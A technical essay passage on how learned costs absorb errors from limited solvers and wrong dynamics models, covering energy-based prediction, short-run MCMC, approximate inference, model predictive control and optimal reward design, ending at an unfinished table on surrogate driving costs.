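Researchers have studied this effect most closely in prediction, where a neural network assigns a cost, usually called an energy, to every possible answer, and a solver looks for the one with the lowest. In *End-to-End Learning for Structured Prediction Energy Networks*, Belanger, Yang and McCallum (2017) trained such networks by unrolling gradient descent. They saw the dependence on the solver as an advantage because it produces an energy "precisely tuned for a particular test-time energy minimization procedure". They also found it important to use the same number of steps in training and testing.

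Belanger and colleagues got some of their best results from very short runs. In removing noise from depth images, networks trained with 3 steps did somewhat better than networks trained with 20, and their best system reached a signal-to-noise score of 40.4, against 36.3 for an earlier method. They concede that with so few steps the procedure may no longer minimise the energy at all, but accept this if the predictions are accurate. That is reasonable if the goal is only to produce clean images, but not if the energy is also meant to describe what a clean image is.

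Amos and Yarats showed the effect on a problem small enough to plot. They trained a network to learn the curve y = x·sin(x) for x between 0 and 2π. For each x, the network defined an energy over y, and the prediction was whatever y the solver returned. Training reduced the squared distance between this prediction and the true value. One version used gradient descent from y = 0, with ten steps and a step size of 0.1, the same settings as in the cyclist example. The other used their differentiable form of the cross-entropy method. The cross-entropy method draws random candidates from a bell curve, keeps the best, fits a new bell curve to them and repeats. The cut-off between kept and rejected candidates ordinarily has no useful derivative, so Amos and Yarats replaced it with a gradual weighting. This solver ran for ten iterations of 100 candidates each, with about ten kept.

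Both versions reached the same training loss, but their energy surfaces looked quite different. With the cross-entropy method, the energy had local minima around the true curve. With gradient descent, the surface sloped from the starting point towards the right answer, but it did not have to level out to a minimum where the tenth step ended. For example, the energy −y·x·sin(x) has no minimum in y wherever x·sin(x) is not zero, yet ten gradient descent steps of size 0.1 from y = 0 arrive exactly at x·sin(x), and twenty would arrive at twice that value.

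Amos and Yarats then took networks trained with ten steps and ran them with other numbers of steps, using three training runs for each method. The predictions of the gradient-descent version quickly became unreasonable. Changing the number of steps is a small change of planner, and the methods' equal training losses did not show which energy would still work after it.

Exarchos, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *NOVAS*, reproduced the test with code from Amos and added their own solver. Like the cross-entropy method, it samples candidates from a bell curve, but it moves the centre towards an average of all of them, weighted by how low their energy is. They found the same contrast between gradient descent and sampling. Gradient descent reached a very low loss with an energy that did not reflect the true curve, which they attribute to a faulty inner search that the network "learns to compensate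 for". They consider the result closer to ordinary regression than to energy-based prediction, which fits the formula above, where the slope of the energy is the regression curve. Both sampling solvers placed the low energies along the true curve and kept working when the number of iterations changed. The cross-entropy method needed more iterations than the new solver to reach the same loss.

Exarchos and colleagues also trained one version of their solver with all ten iterations unrolled and another with gradients passing only through the last. Both learned the correct energy, so passing gradients back through the whole search does not by itself cause the distortion. With gradient descent, the distortion arose because ten steps could reach the right answer on a surface that had no minimum there.

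### Sampling solvers have settings too

Exarchos and colleagues read the earlier experiment as showing that the cross-entropy method does not overfit to its settings. Amos and Yarats are more cautious and say their method can overfit in similar, though less obvious, ways. Their caution seems justified, because both studies swapped solvers by changing the number of iterations, and a sampling solver has other settings. Exarchos and colleagues report that their solver's output was insensitive to most of these but depended significantly on the width of the bell curve.

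A learned cost could absorb a solver setting such as λ, which controls how strongly the solver favours low costs. Suppose a demonstrator always leaves a gap of exactly 1 metre when passing a cyclist. The learned cost forbids any gap below some minimum m and adds 1 for every metre above it, so the best gap is m. The solver draws candidate gaps evenly over a wide range and returns their average, weighted by exp(−cost/λ). Candidates below m get no weight, and those above it get less weight the larger they are, so the average comes out at m + λ. With λ = 0.2, the fit has to set m to 0.8 to reproduce the demonstrator's 1 metre. A solver that finds the exact minimum would then pass the cyclist at 0.8 metres.

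Xu, Gao and Hsu's planner averages sampled control sequences in much the same way. A method that narrows its sampling with each iteration reduces this error, provided it runs long enough for the sampling to become narrow.

A solver can also perform well on a larger problem after the number of iterations changes. Exarchos and colleagues applied theirs to a simulated investment task with 100 stocks, minimising a partly learned function. They trained with 5 iterations and ran the result with 50, and the strategy beat the market index by almost 5% on average over a year. They do not report how it did with 5 iterations, so the effect of the change is unknown.

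### Energies that only work with short sampling runs

The same thing happens when the learned function describes a distribution instead of a single best answer. An energy-based model of images gives low energy to likely images. To train it, a program generates images from the current energy, then lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of generated ones, repeating these steps until the two groups match. The horizon-limited method of Xu, Gao and Hsu updates its cost the same way, with the expert's states in place of real images.

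Generating images from an energy requires Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which changes an image in many small random steps. This work commonly uses Langevin dynamics, a version of MCMC in which each step moves downhill in energy and adds some noise. It produces images in the proportions that the energy implies if it runs for long enough, but this can take impractically long for complicated energies, so programs stop early.

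Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, did this on purpose. They always started from random noise, always ran the same number of steps (between 5 and 100, for example) and trained as though the results were proper samples. The method generated realistic faces. They call the result a wrong sampler of a wrong model, and their analysis shows why it nevertheless works. Let h(x) be the features of an image x that the energy weighs, p_θ the distribution that the energy implies, and q_θ the distribution of images after K steps. Training stops when

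average of h under q_θ = average of h in the data.

The condition contains q_θ rather than p_θ, so p_θ generally does not match the data when the condition holds. The sampler moves toward p_θ without reaching it and stops at the data, just as the ten-step solver stopped at 1 metre on its way to 1.535. With more steps, p_θ gets closer to the best model that the features allow, so the mismatch shrinks. Because of this mismatch, Nijkamp and colleagues discard the energy after training and keep only the sampler. They mention inverse optimal control as a possible use of the scheme, but someone who wants to know the demonstrator's cost would need the energy.

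In a companion study, *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019) ran long sampling chains on energies that produced realistic images in short runs. The images became oversaturated, looked nothing like the training data, and had much lower energy. The researchers found the same defect in every earlier model of this type that they examined, and say that nobody seems to have noticed it before. People had judged the models by their short runs, which looked good.

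The problem is not visible in the training record either. Training usually looks healthy when the average energies of real and generated images stay close, with their difference swinging around zero. Nijkamp and colleagues observed this whether or not the sampler had converged. They also trained energies whose long runs remained realistic, but this required carefully tuned noise and, in one case, 500 sampling steps per update, with each run continuing from earlier samples instead of starting afresh. A faithful energy is therefore possible, but someone interested only in good images has no reason to do the extra tuning and sampling.

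### A solver caught in the wrong basin

Running a solver for longer doesn't help if it is converging to the wrong minimum. Suppose a van has broken down in the road, and a plan is the car's sideways position when it reaches the van. At position 0 the car passes on a gravel shoulder, at a true cost of 1. At position 1 it hits the van, at a cost of 10, and at position 2 it passes in the free lane on the far side, at a cost of 0. The cost changes linearly between these positions, so the curve has two basins, one at the shoulder and a deeper one at the free lane, separated by the collision.

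The demonstrator takes the free lane. The solver starts with a plan to drive straight on, along the shoulder. Every small change to this plan brings the car closer to the van and raises the cost, so a solver that moves downhill in small steps stays at 0, no matter how many steps it is allowed.

To reproduce the demonstration, the learned cost must fall all the way from 0 to 2. The fit can flatten the barrier, for instance by reducing the cost of hitting the van from 10 to 0.5. Or it can raise the near basin, by giving the shoulder a cost above 10. Either way, hitting the van becomes cheaper than driving on gravel, which is the reverse of the demonstrator's preference. The car does not hit the van in this situation, because the collision is only a plan that the solver passes through on its way to a better one. (A solver with large steps has another way out, since a sharp drop in cost right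 beside the starting point could carry it over the barrier in one leap. That cost would then depend on the step size.)

The understated collision cost matters when the situation changes. Suppose oncoming traffic raises the cost of the free lane to 10, while the learned costs are 1 for taking the shoulder and 0.5 for hitting the van. A planner that compares every plan picks the collision. The original solver does too, because it moves downhill from the shoulder to the collision and stops there. With the true costs, both would have kept to the shoulder. An absorbed error can therefore cause harm without a change of planner if the car meets a situation the demonstrations did not cover.

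A demonstration with oncoming traffic would expose the problem. The demonstrator would stay on the shoulder, and the solver could reproduce this only if the van had a higher cost than the shoulder, so no fixed pair of costs would fit both recordings. As with the signalling lorry, a more flexible cost function would hide the conflict again, for example by assigning a low cost to hitting the van whenever the lane beyond it is free.

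While the solver sits at 0, lowering the barrier slightly doesn't move it, so the gradient with respect to the barrier's height is zero and gradient-based fitting may never start to lower the barrier. The mismatch then stays large, so the engineer can see that something is wrong. A derivative-free search tries whole sets of costs and can find one with a low barrier, so it is more likely to absorb the fault. Jain and colleagues report a lane merge in which a changed cost gets a local solver out of a similar trap.

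Exarchos and colleagues note that the best plan can jump abruptly as the parameters change, and that any local solver needs a starting guess that avoids the wrong local optima. Sampling over a wide area makes a solver more likely to escape a narrow local optimum. In the example, a solver that sampled positions across the whole road would find the free lane with the true costs, so the fit would have nothing to correct. Another option is to allow only convex costs, which have no separate basins, but that rules out many useful costs. Belanger and colleagues could not get reasonable results on noisy images with a network restricted in this way, although on a language task it scored 80.3, against 80.7 for their unrestricted network.

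### When matched errors cancel

Statisticians met the same problem in models of many linked variables, such as the pixels of an image, where computing exact probabilities takes too long. The model's parameters correspond to the cost, and the approximate computation corresponds to the planner. Wainwright (2006), in *Inconsistent parameter estimation in Markov random fields*, proved that if an approximate method will later use the parameters, it can be better to learn the wrong ones, even with unlimited data.

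The task was to learn a model from clean examples and then use it to remove noise from a new observation. Let μ(θ) be the exact probabilities that a model with parameters θ gives to the values of each variable and each linked pair, and τ(θ) the approximate ones. If θ* are the true parameters, fitting through the approximation finds θ̂ such that

τ(θ̂) = μ(θ*).

The fitted parameters differ from the true ones, but the approximate method turns them into the correct probabilities. If the new observation is pure noise, so that the prediction rests on the model alone, the two errors cancel exactly and the prediction is as good as the best possible one. An informative observation shifts the parameters by some amount δ, and the cancellation is then no longer exact. Wainwright bounds the difference:

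‖τ(θ̂ + δ) − μ(θ* + δ)‖ ≤ L ‖δ‖,

where L measures how differently the exact and approximate methods respond to a change in the parameters. When the observation is almost free of noise, errors in the probabilities hardly matter, because the prediction can simply follow the observation. The loss is therefore small at both extremes, and in between it depends on L.

This supports imitation using a learned cost with its original planner, but within limits. The errors in the cost and the planner cancel under the conditions used to fit the cost, but can stop cancelling as conditions move away from those. If the solver's output can change suddenly, there is no useful bound on how quickly this happens.

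In Wainwright's experiments on a grid of 64 variables, using the same approximate method for fitting and prediction was not enough to keep error low when the method was unstable. The experiments compared belief propagation, in which neighbouring variables repeatedly exchange messages about their likely values, with a reweighted form that has a proven limit on how sharply its output can change. With weak links between the variables, both methods came within 1% of the best possible error. With strong links, ordinary belief propagation could have an error 50% above the best possible, sometimes worse than ignoring the links altogether, while the reweighted form remained stable.

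The fitted parameters can also depend heavily on the method. For each link, the reweighted method learns the parameter that belief propagation would learn, multiplied by a weight. On this grid the weights must average 63/112, or about 0.56, so the same data produce links that are on average little more than half as strong under the reweighted method. Each set of parameters reproduces the observed frequencies when used with the method that learned it, so neither set can simply be read as the true strength of the links.

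### When no fit can compensate, and when the right one looks wrong

*Structured Learning with Approximate Inference*, by Kulesza and Pereira, gives two small examples in which approximation causes learning to fail. In one, no parameters can make up for the solver's error. Three variables form a triangle, and their permitted labels allow only one pair to match at a time. Each pair has a strength, and the task is to match the strongest pair. For strengths of 4, 3 and 3, an exact solver with equal weights finds the right answer, which scores 4. The approximate solver may also split a variable half and half between its two labels. Splitting all three variables gives a score of half the total strength, (4 + 3 + 3)/2 = 5. This is higher than 4, so the solver returns this useless answer.

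Learned weights cannot correct this by favouring one pair without getting another training case wrong. The training data also contain the cases 3, 4, 3 and 3, 3, 4, and one of these goes wrong if any weight falls below three quarters of another. Within that limit, splitting always scores more than 4.25 times the weight of the pair that should win, while the correct answer scores 4 times that weight. The solver's score is still guaranteed to be within a factor of 1.5 of the true optimum throughout, so a bound on a solver's error does not ensure that a cost can be learned through it.

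In the other example, suitable parameters exist for the approximate solver, but they are the opposite of the ones an exact solver needs. Four linked variables must all take the same label, +1 or −1. Two carry evidence of strength A and two carry evidence of strength B. Exact computation gives the sign of A + B, but belief propagation gives the sign of A + 1.089·B, because the two B variables are linked to each other and their messages reinforce the evidence they share. This small bias determines which weights fit a training set of two cases. The weights (1, −1) label both cases correctly with belief propagation and both wrongly with exact computation, while the weights (−1, 1) do the reverse. A model trained with belief propagation would therefore get both cases wrong if an exact solver replaced it.

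The perceptron, a standard learning rule, never finds the weights that work with belief propagation. After a mistake, it changes the weights in the direction that would help an exact solver. Here each pass through the data moves them by (−0.05, 0.05), directly away from (1, −1), and the updates never stop. Kulesza and Pereira point out that a slow search over a grid of weights would succeed. They also prove that the perceptron makes only a limited number of mistakes with the solver from the triangle example if some weights separate the data with a margin under that solver.

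An unrolled solver largely avoids the perceptron's failure, because its gradient is computed through the steps the solver takes. For the same reason, the fit moves towards parameters that suit that solver, even if they have the wrong sign for an exact solver.

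## How a wrong model of the world enters the cost

A planner can compare every plan to the end of the task and still choose badly if its dynamics model is wrong. Suppose a drone moves along a line in a steady wind, much like the car in the crosswind that Jain and colleagues simulated. Its position changes from x to

x′ = x + u + 0.5,

where u is the commanded move and 0.5 is the push of the wind. The planner's model leaves out the wind and predicts x′ = x + u. The demonstrator allows for the wind and always lands at 0, which takes the command −x − 0.5.

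The learned cost is (x′ − t)², where the target t is the only adjustable number. Under the windless model, the planner commands u = t − x, which matches the demonstrator's command from every starting position if and only if t = −0.5. The fit is then perfect and the drone lands at 0, but anyone who reads the cost as a preference will conclude that the demonstrator wants the drone at −0.5. If an engineer later adds the wind to the model but keeps the cost, the planner corrects for the wind and the drone lands at −0.5.

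This fit compares commands. A fit that compared predicted and recorded landing points would give t = 0, which is the right cost, but the wind would then carry the drone to 0.5. With the windless model, either the cost or the behaviour has to be wrong.

### A cost that makes up for the model

Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a suitable cost can make up for almost any wrong model. They work in reinforcement learning (RL), where a program improves a controller by trial and error, using costs it measures on the real system. Let L(s, a) be the true cost of action a in state s, and V*(s) the lowest expected total cost from s onwards in the real world. If the first action is a, the lowest total is

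Q*(s, a) = L(s, a) + γ E_true[V*(s′)].

Here E_true averages over the states that really follow, and E_model will average over those the model predicts. Gros and Zanon give the planner V* as its terminal cost and replace the true stage cost with

L̂(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E_model[V*(s′)].

With these two costs and any horizon, the planner chooses the action that is optimal in the real world, even though its model is wrong. The total it calculates for each first action is also correct, because it equals Q*.

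The proof adds up the costs along a predicted path. Each stage subtracts the discounted V* of the next predicted state, and the following stage, or the terminal cost, adds it back. Over N steps this leaves

Q*(s₀, a₀) + Σₖ γᵏ E_model[Q*(sₖ, aₖ) − V*(sₖ)],

with k running from 1 to N − 1. Each difference in the sum is the extra cost of choosing aₖ over the best action in sₖ. It is never negative, and it is zero for the best action. The optimal policy therefore minimises every term at once, whichever states the model predicts.

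The theorem assumes that the expected V* stays finite along the path the model predicts for the optimal policy. A model would violate this assumption if it predicted that the optimal actions lead to a crash with infinite cost. The terminal cost can be dropped only if the horizon is infinite and γᴺ E_model[V*(s_N)] shrinks to zero as N grows. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists robust, stochastic and mixed-integer MPC, with or without discounting, among the schemes the result covers within these limits.

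The adjustable cost must also be flexible enough to represent L̂. Gros and Zanon say that in most non-trivial cases it is not, and that calculating L̂ would require knowing the real dynamics. They therefore use RL to tune a simpler cost and accept an approximate result.

In RL the designer still has the true cost L, since the program measures it during training, but someone who learns a cost from demonstrations has no record of L. If the demonstrator acts optimally, planning with L̂ and the wrong model reproduces every action. Like the corridor's arrival reward, L̂ also matches a demonstrator who errs according to the softmax rule, so no other cost can fit the demonstrations better through that model.

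### What the absorbed error depends on

Substituting the equation for Q* into the definition of L̂ gives the absorbed error:

L̂(s, a) − L(s, a) = γ (E_true[V*(s′)] − E_model[V*(s′)]).

The correction is the discounted difference in future cost, V*, between the state an action actually leads to and the state the model predicts. If the model misses the true next state by a small amount e, the difference is roughly γ times e times the slope of V*. A large prediction error may therefore need no correction if V* is the same at both states, while a small one may need a large correction where V* changes sharply. Because V* covers the rest of the task, the correction also depends on the true costs and dynamics of every later step.

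The formula reproduces the wind example. Let the true cost be s², the squared distance of the current position from 0. One command is enough to reach 0, so V*(s) = s², and the absorbed error is

γ[(s + u + 0.5)² − (s + u)²] = γ(s + u + 0.25).

This term rises with the predicted landing point s + u, so it pushes the planner towards lower positions. Adding it to the squared distance of the landing point gives γ(s + u + 0.5)², which is lowest when the predicted landing point is −0.5, the same target as before.

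### A better model can make behaviour worse

The correction in L̂ is specific to one model. If that model becomes exact, the right correction is zero, and any correction left in the cost biases the planner away from the best action.

An example from Gros and Zanon shows how much the planner's cost can differ from the true cost when its model is wrong. The true dynamics are s′ = s + a, the true cost is s² + 2a², and γ is 1. The best action is a = −0.5s, which halves the state at every step for a total cost of 2s². The planner's model is s′ = 2s + a, and the theorem gives the stage cost −5s² − 4sa + 2a² and the terminal cost 2s′². With these costs, the planner chooses the best action even though its model is wrong.

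Now suppose an engineer installs the correct model and keeps both costs. Looking one step ahead, the planner minimises

−5s² − 4sa + 2a² + 2(s + a)² = −3s² + 4a²,

so it chooses a = 0. The state never moves, and the true cost of s² per step accumulates forever. With two steps of lookahead, the problem has no solution at all, because the calculated total keeps falling as the first action grows.

Partly correcting the model also does harm. With the model s′ = 1.5s + a, which has half the original's error, the one-step planner chooses a = −0.25s, and the true total cost rises from 2s² to about 2.57s².

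### When the correction does no harm

If the absorbed error is the same for every state and action, it adds the same amount to all plans of equal length and cannot affect the choice between them. The cost then works as well with the correct model as with the wrong one, provided the plan does not influence when the task ends.

Anand, Bahari Kordabad and colleagues (2024), in *Optimality Conditions for Model Predictive Control*, reached the same condition from a different question. They asked which wrong models lead to optimal behaviour with the true cost left unchanged. It is sufficient that

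E_true[V*(s′)] − E_model[V*(s′)] = Δ

for all states and actions, with Δ a constant. Their full condition is weaker, since the model only has to make the best actions come out best and can misjudge the cost of the others.

An error that varies between states but is the same for every action available in a given state is harmless when the planner looks one step ahead, but can do harm when it looks further, as in the corridor.

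Random noise is the standard example of a modelling error that doesn't affect behaviour. Suppose the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic, and the model leaves out noise with zero mean and fixed variance σ². If V*(s) is 2s² plus a constant, the noise raises the expected V* of the next state by 2σ², whatever the state and action. Because the increase is the same for every action, even strong noise of this kind needs no correction that affects behaviour. Leaving out a steady wind does require such a correction, even if the wind is slight.

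In *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal*, Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025) argue that a model which predicts only the average next state is nearly optimal in many smooth tracking problems, where the system settles close to a target. Their counterexample is a home battery whose charge must stay between 0 and 1. Energy costs twice as much to buy as it earns when sold, and household use randomly shifts the charge by up to 0.05 per step. A linear model predicts the average next charge exactly, but its policy differs markedly from the optimal one. The optimal policy often runs the battery nearly empty, where a random shift can incur a heavy penalty. A cost fitted through this noise-free model would have to add a penalty for actions that leave the battery nearly empty, so the correction would differ between actions.

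Gros and Zanon ran a related simulation in which random disturbances repeatedly pushed a system past a limit. When RL could change the costs and limits but not the model, it improved performance mainly by tightening the limits. If an engineer then gave the planner a model of the disturbances and required it to respect the tightened limits under all of them, the planner would allow for the disturbances twice.

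### Corrections in working controllers

*Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues, 2026) builds on the theorem but keeps the correction separate from the true cost. Its controller supplies heat to a simulated district heating network at the lowest price and uses a neural network to predict temperatures and flows. The controller's cost has a fixed part, based on energy prices, and an adjustable part that starts at zero. When performance leaves its normal range, RL tunes the adjustable part together with safety margins on the limits. If that fails, the controller learns a new model from fresh data and resets all the adjustable terms to zero.

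Mallick and colleagues tested three changes. In the first, the supplied water was a degree colder than the temperature the controller had set, a constant offset like the wind. In the second, heat demand moved slightly outside the range on which the model had trained. Tuning restored acceptable performance in both cases, largely by making the controller more cautious. In the third, demand shifted much further, tuning failed, and the controller needed a new model. The theorem guarantees that a suitable cost exists even for large model errors, but the simple penalties and margins available here were evidently not flexible enough to represent it.

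The reset follows from the formula, because a correction for the old model is wrong for the new one. Mallick and colleagues do not report a run that used the new model with the old correction, so their results do not show how much damage the reset prevented.

*Intersection of Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization for Intelligent Control* (2025) describes a more direct approach, which includes the difference between the true and predicted dynamics in the stage cost. The approach assumes that this difference can be identified perfectly. But an engineer who knew it perfectly could add it to the model instead of changing the cost.

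Sometimes the model is hard to correct. In *Policy Optimization with Differentiable MPC*, Zuliani, Balta and Lygeros (2026) simulated a racing car on a track whose curvature acts as an unknown disturbance, which prevents their method from identifying the car's dynamics. They kept an inaccurate model and tuned only the planner's cost. This reduced the true cost of a run from 380 to 247. The best possible run with full knowledge has a cost of 210, so tuning closed about 78% of the gap. Some of this gain may have come from compensating for the short horizon, five steps of 0.01 seconds each, rather than for the inaccurate model.

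### Learning the model and the cost together

The fit could instead adjust both the cost and the model. In the wind example, let w be the model's estimate of the wind. The planner commands u = t − w − x, which matches the demonstrator whenever t − w = −0.5. The correct pair, t = 0 and w = 0.5, fits no better than t = −0.5 and w = 0, or t = 10 and w = 10.5, so comparing commands determines only t − w. If the fit also scores the model's predictions against the recorded positions, it can determine w, because a drone that stays at 0 under the command −0.5 must be in a wind of 0.5.

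RL that adjusts the model, cost and limits together to improve performance has the same ambiguity. When Gros and Zanon used it this way, the controller performed better than with a fixed model, but the model did not converge to the real system. In *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), Cai, Vamvoudakis and colleagues tune a walking robot's model and costs together so that the total cost the planner predicts matches the total measured in simulation. They attribute the initial mismatch mainly to the model, but changing either the model or the costs can meet their objective.

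The model can also absorb an error while the cost stays fixed. Anand, Sawant and colleagues started with the best-fitting model of a simulated house with heat pumps, which left out only the random noise. They then used RL to adjust the model's parameters for better control instead of better prediction, which improved performance by about 9%. The cost still represented what its designers intended, but the model was no longer the best available predictor of the house's behavior.

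Zuliani and colleagues compared joint tuning with separate learning on randomly generated linear systems, starting from models that were 30% off. In one version, tuning could move the planner's model anywhere within the range the data allowed. In the other, the planner always used the best current estimate from the data, and tuning changed only the cost. The final cost was on average 30% higher in the first version than for a controller that knew the dynamics and all future disturbances, and 11% higher in the second. Zuliani and colleagues attribute the second version's better result to its having fewer parameters to tune. They also prove that both versions converge to a point where no small adjustment helps, provided the estimate of the dynamics becomes exact. Otherwise, they can guarantee only a suboptimal solution.

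Tuning the cost can still help when the model is accurate. In the same experiments, a standard controller with the identified model and a terminal cost calculated from the true cost had a total cost about 195% higher than the all-knowing controller's. The planner looked only five steps ahead, and the standard terminal cost ignored the limits on its actions, so the tuned costs had faults other than model error to offset. In *Model-Agnostic Meta Learning for Differentiable MPC* (2026), learning the dynamics separately halved the controller's cost by the 20th episode, but tuning still helped when the model was accurate from the start.

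In *Soft MPCritic*, Banker, Lawrence and Mesbah (2026) separate the parts further. They leave the stage cost as given, train several models purely to predict the next state, and learn only a terminal cost through the planner, so only the terminal cost can absorb errors.

Learning an accurate model separately can be difficult when the only data are good demonstrations. The drone's demonstrator always lands at 0, so the model x′ = b(x + u + 0.5) fits the recordings for every value of b, including b = 0, at which commands have no effect. Determining b requires data from commands that the demonstrator would not normally give.

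*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a home heating controller whose cost function was learned through a model the researchers knew was imperfect. An accurate model would have required heating patterns outside the usual range, but they wanted the controller to begin by imitating normal operation. The controller still saved a significant amount of energy with little loss of comfort. The learned cost also penalised use of the backup heater, although nobody had programmed it to. That penalty may reflect a real preference in the demonstrations, or it may offset an error in the heating model.

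## Costs chosen on purpose to suit a limited planner

Gros and Zanon know the true cost and deliberately give the planner a different one. A designer can do the same for a planner with a short horizon, a weak solver or poor sensors. Jain and colleagues call the replacement a surrogate cost. Because the true cost is known in these studies, we can see how far the best-performing cost departs from it.

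### The optimal reward problem

Designers usually give a program the same reward they use to judge it. In 2009 Singh, Lewis and Barto separated the two rewards while studying how evolution might shape an animal's drives. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, illustrates the idea with an example from economics. Many people fear a snake even after being told it is harmless. People are bad at telling snakes apart and a mistake can be fatal, so fearing all snakes may serve them better than trying to fear only the dangerous ones.

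Let G(R) be an agent that acts on the reward R, and U(h) the total that a history h earns under the designer's own reward. The optimal reward problem is to find

R* = arg max_R E[U(h)], where h is the history that G(R) produces.

The agent pursues a reward R, but the designer evaluates its behavior with the designer's own reward, U. The designer searches a chosen set of rewards for R*, the one that leads the agent to score highest under U. If the set includes U, an agent given R* does at least as well under U as an agent given U itself.

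In the lane example, the three-step planner never passes the lorry if it uses the true weight of 4, and the true cost over the two situations is 15 + 3.75 = 18.75. With any weight between 0.75 and 3, the total is 4 + 3.75 = 7.75, the lowest possible. A designer who knows the true weight is 4 would therefore still give this planner a weight of 2.

Fitting to the demonstrations gave exactly the same range because any cost that makes the planner copy an optimal demonstrator also gives the lowest possible true cost. A perfect fit therefore solves the optimal reward problem for the demonstrated situations, even though the person doing the fitting never sees the true cost.

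The best reward can reverse the designer's preferences. In one of Sorg's experiments, an agent on a small grid can eat worms, which the designer values at 0.04 each, or use them as bait for fish, which are worth 1 each. Fishing is harder to learn, because the agent has to carry a worm around several barriers without eating it. The agent learns by trial and error over a lifetime with a fixed number of steps. With a lifetime of about 12,000 to 25,000 steps, it has time to learn to fish but not to benefit from it, so the best reward gives a large bonus for worms and a large penalty for fish. With lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward favours fish and heavily penalises eating worms, because eating them would distract the agent from learning to fish. With the designer's own reward, agents turned to fishing only when their lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps.

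### Foraging with limited foresight or limited sight

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, applied the idea to agents that plan. A simulated bird lives on a 3-by-3 grid divided into three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's reward is 1 per worm. The bird learns a model of the grid and uses it to plan d steps ahead. From some positions, it must plan 8 steps ahead to reach a worm.

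When no worm is within d steps, every plan has zero reward and the bird wanders at random. Sorg and colleagues therefore added a bonus of 1 − 1/c for an action that the bird last took in the same state c steps ago. The bonus makes the bird search the corridors systematically until a worm comes within range. For each depth from 0 to 9, they looked for the best mix of this bonus and the reward for eating.

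The best mix helped at intermediate depths. In some cases the bird did at least as well with it as with the designer's reward and two more steps of lookahead. At depth 0 the bird ignores all rewards and acts at random, so no reward could help. At depth 8 or more, the designer's reward was already optimal.

In another experiment the bird could plan any number of steps ahead but could see a worm only when standing on it. It also planned as if what it saw were the whole state of the world, so it had no record of which corridors it had just found empty. The table gives the average number of worms eaten per step.

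| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded agent | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The unbounded agent remembers where it has looked and plans accordingly. With the best internal reward, the bird scored about 65% as much as the unbounded agent, although the bird's model still could not predict where the food was. With the designer's reward, the bird did far worse than if it had moved at random.

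The best reward badly misrepresents what the designer wants. It gives novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147, although the designer cares only about eating. Someone who knew only this reward would conclude that the bird's main purpose was to vary its movements and that eating worms was secondary.

Sorg and colleagues also tested rewards optimised for one environment in another, keeping the agent the same. One environment had a dark room in which the bird could not tell two cells apart, and the other had a fan that blew the bird away from the worm. The bird's model could represent neither, so with the designer's reward the bird kept trying to go straight through them. The best rewards penalised places where the model's predictions had been wrong, which sent the bird the long way round. In the windy world, the bird earned 0.0335 per step with the designer's reward, 0.0806 with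 the reward optimised for that world, and 0.0782 with the one optimised for the dark room. In the dark room, the two optimised rewards did equally well.

This correction carried over because the bird had the same weakness in both places. It might also still work with a better model, since the penalty depends on prediction errors and would shrink with them. The novelty bonus, however, doesn't depend on the fault it offsets, so a bird that could see every worm would still get the bonus for moving around the grid.

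### Why the benefit should vanish

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a separate internal reward helps less as the designer can choose from a wider range of agents, and that it doesn't help an unbounded agent at all. Sorg's dissertation explains that an unbounded agent pursuing the designer's reward already earns as much of it as any agent can, so no other reward could improve on that. The result at depth 8 is consistent with this.

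Under the conjecture, the gain from searching for a new reward vanishes once the agent's limits are gone, but this does not imply that a reward chosen for a limited agent becomes harmless. In the foraging experiment, Sorg and colleagues optimised a separate reward for each depth and did not report how any reward performed at a different depth.

*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, a companion paper by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, replaced the exhaustive search with a gradient method that improves the reward while the agent is running. In its version of the grid, a worm is never more than six steps away, and adapting the reward brought no gain at a planning depth of 6. At smaller depths, the result depended on how freely the reward could vary. Agents approached the best possible score at all depths when the reward for each combination of observation and action could be adjusted separately.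 With a compact reward based on eating and novelty, agents that planned fewer than three steps ahead fell short.

In another test in the companion paper, the model left out the walls between the corridors. With the freely adjustable reward, agents at every depth still reached the best possible score, but learning took more than ten times as long. The paper proves, by an argument close to that of Gros and Zanon, that such a reward can offset any wrong model. Although the designer cares only about worms, the reward has to discourage plans that run through the missing walls.

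### Surrogate costs for a simulated car

Jain and colleagues brought the problem to the kind of planner that robots use, with continuous states and a solver that searches locally. Let C be the true cost, C_θ′ the surrogate and T the length of the task. They look for

θ′ = arg min E[ Σₜ C(xₜ, uₜ(θ′)) ], with t from 0 to T − 1,

where uₜ(θ′) is the first action of the plan that MPC makes at time t using C_θ′, and the average is over starting states and the behaviour of the other driver. The planner minimises the surrogate over its own short plans, but the search scores the path that the car actually drives, over the whole task and on the true cost.

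The planner looks 5 steps ahead, while the tasks last 15 or 20 steps. It normally runs 100 steps of gradient descent from each of three starting guesses (straight on, left and right) and keeps the plan with the lowest cost. The cost is a weighted sum of terms for speed, collisions, leaving the road and position relative to the lanes. Jain and colleagues searched for the weights with CMA-ES, a derivative-free method that samples candidates from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards those that score well. They stopped after 85 candidates and kept the best. CMA-ES outperformed random search with the same number of candidates.

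Each of the three driving scenes targets a different planner fault. In the first, the car passes a slower one. In the second, it merges behind a neighbouring car, and the planner has only one starting guess. In the third, it follows a slow driver who straddles the lane line before choosing a side. The table shows how much each surrogate reduced the true cost compared with planning on the true cost directly.

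| Fault | How the surrogate differs from the true cost | Reduction in true cost |
|---|---|---|
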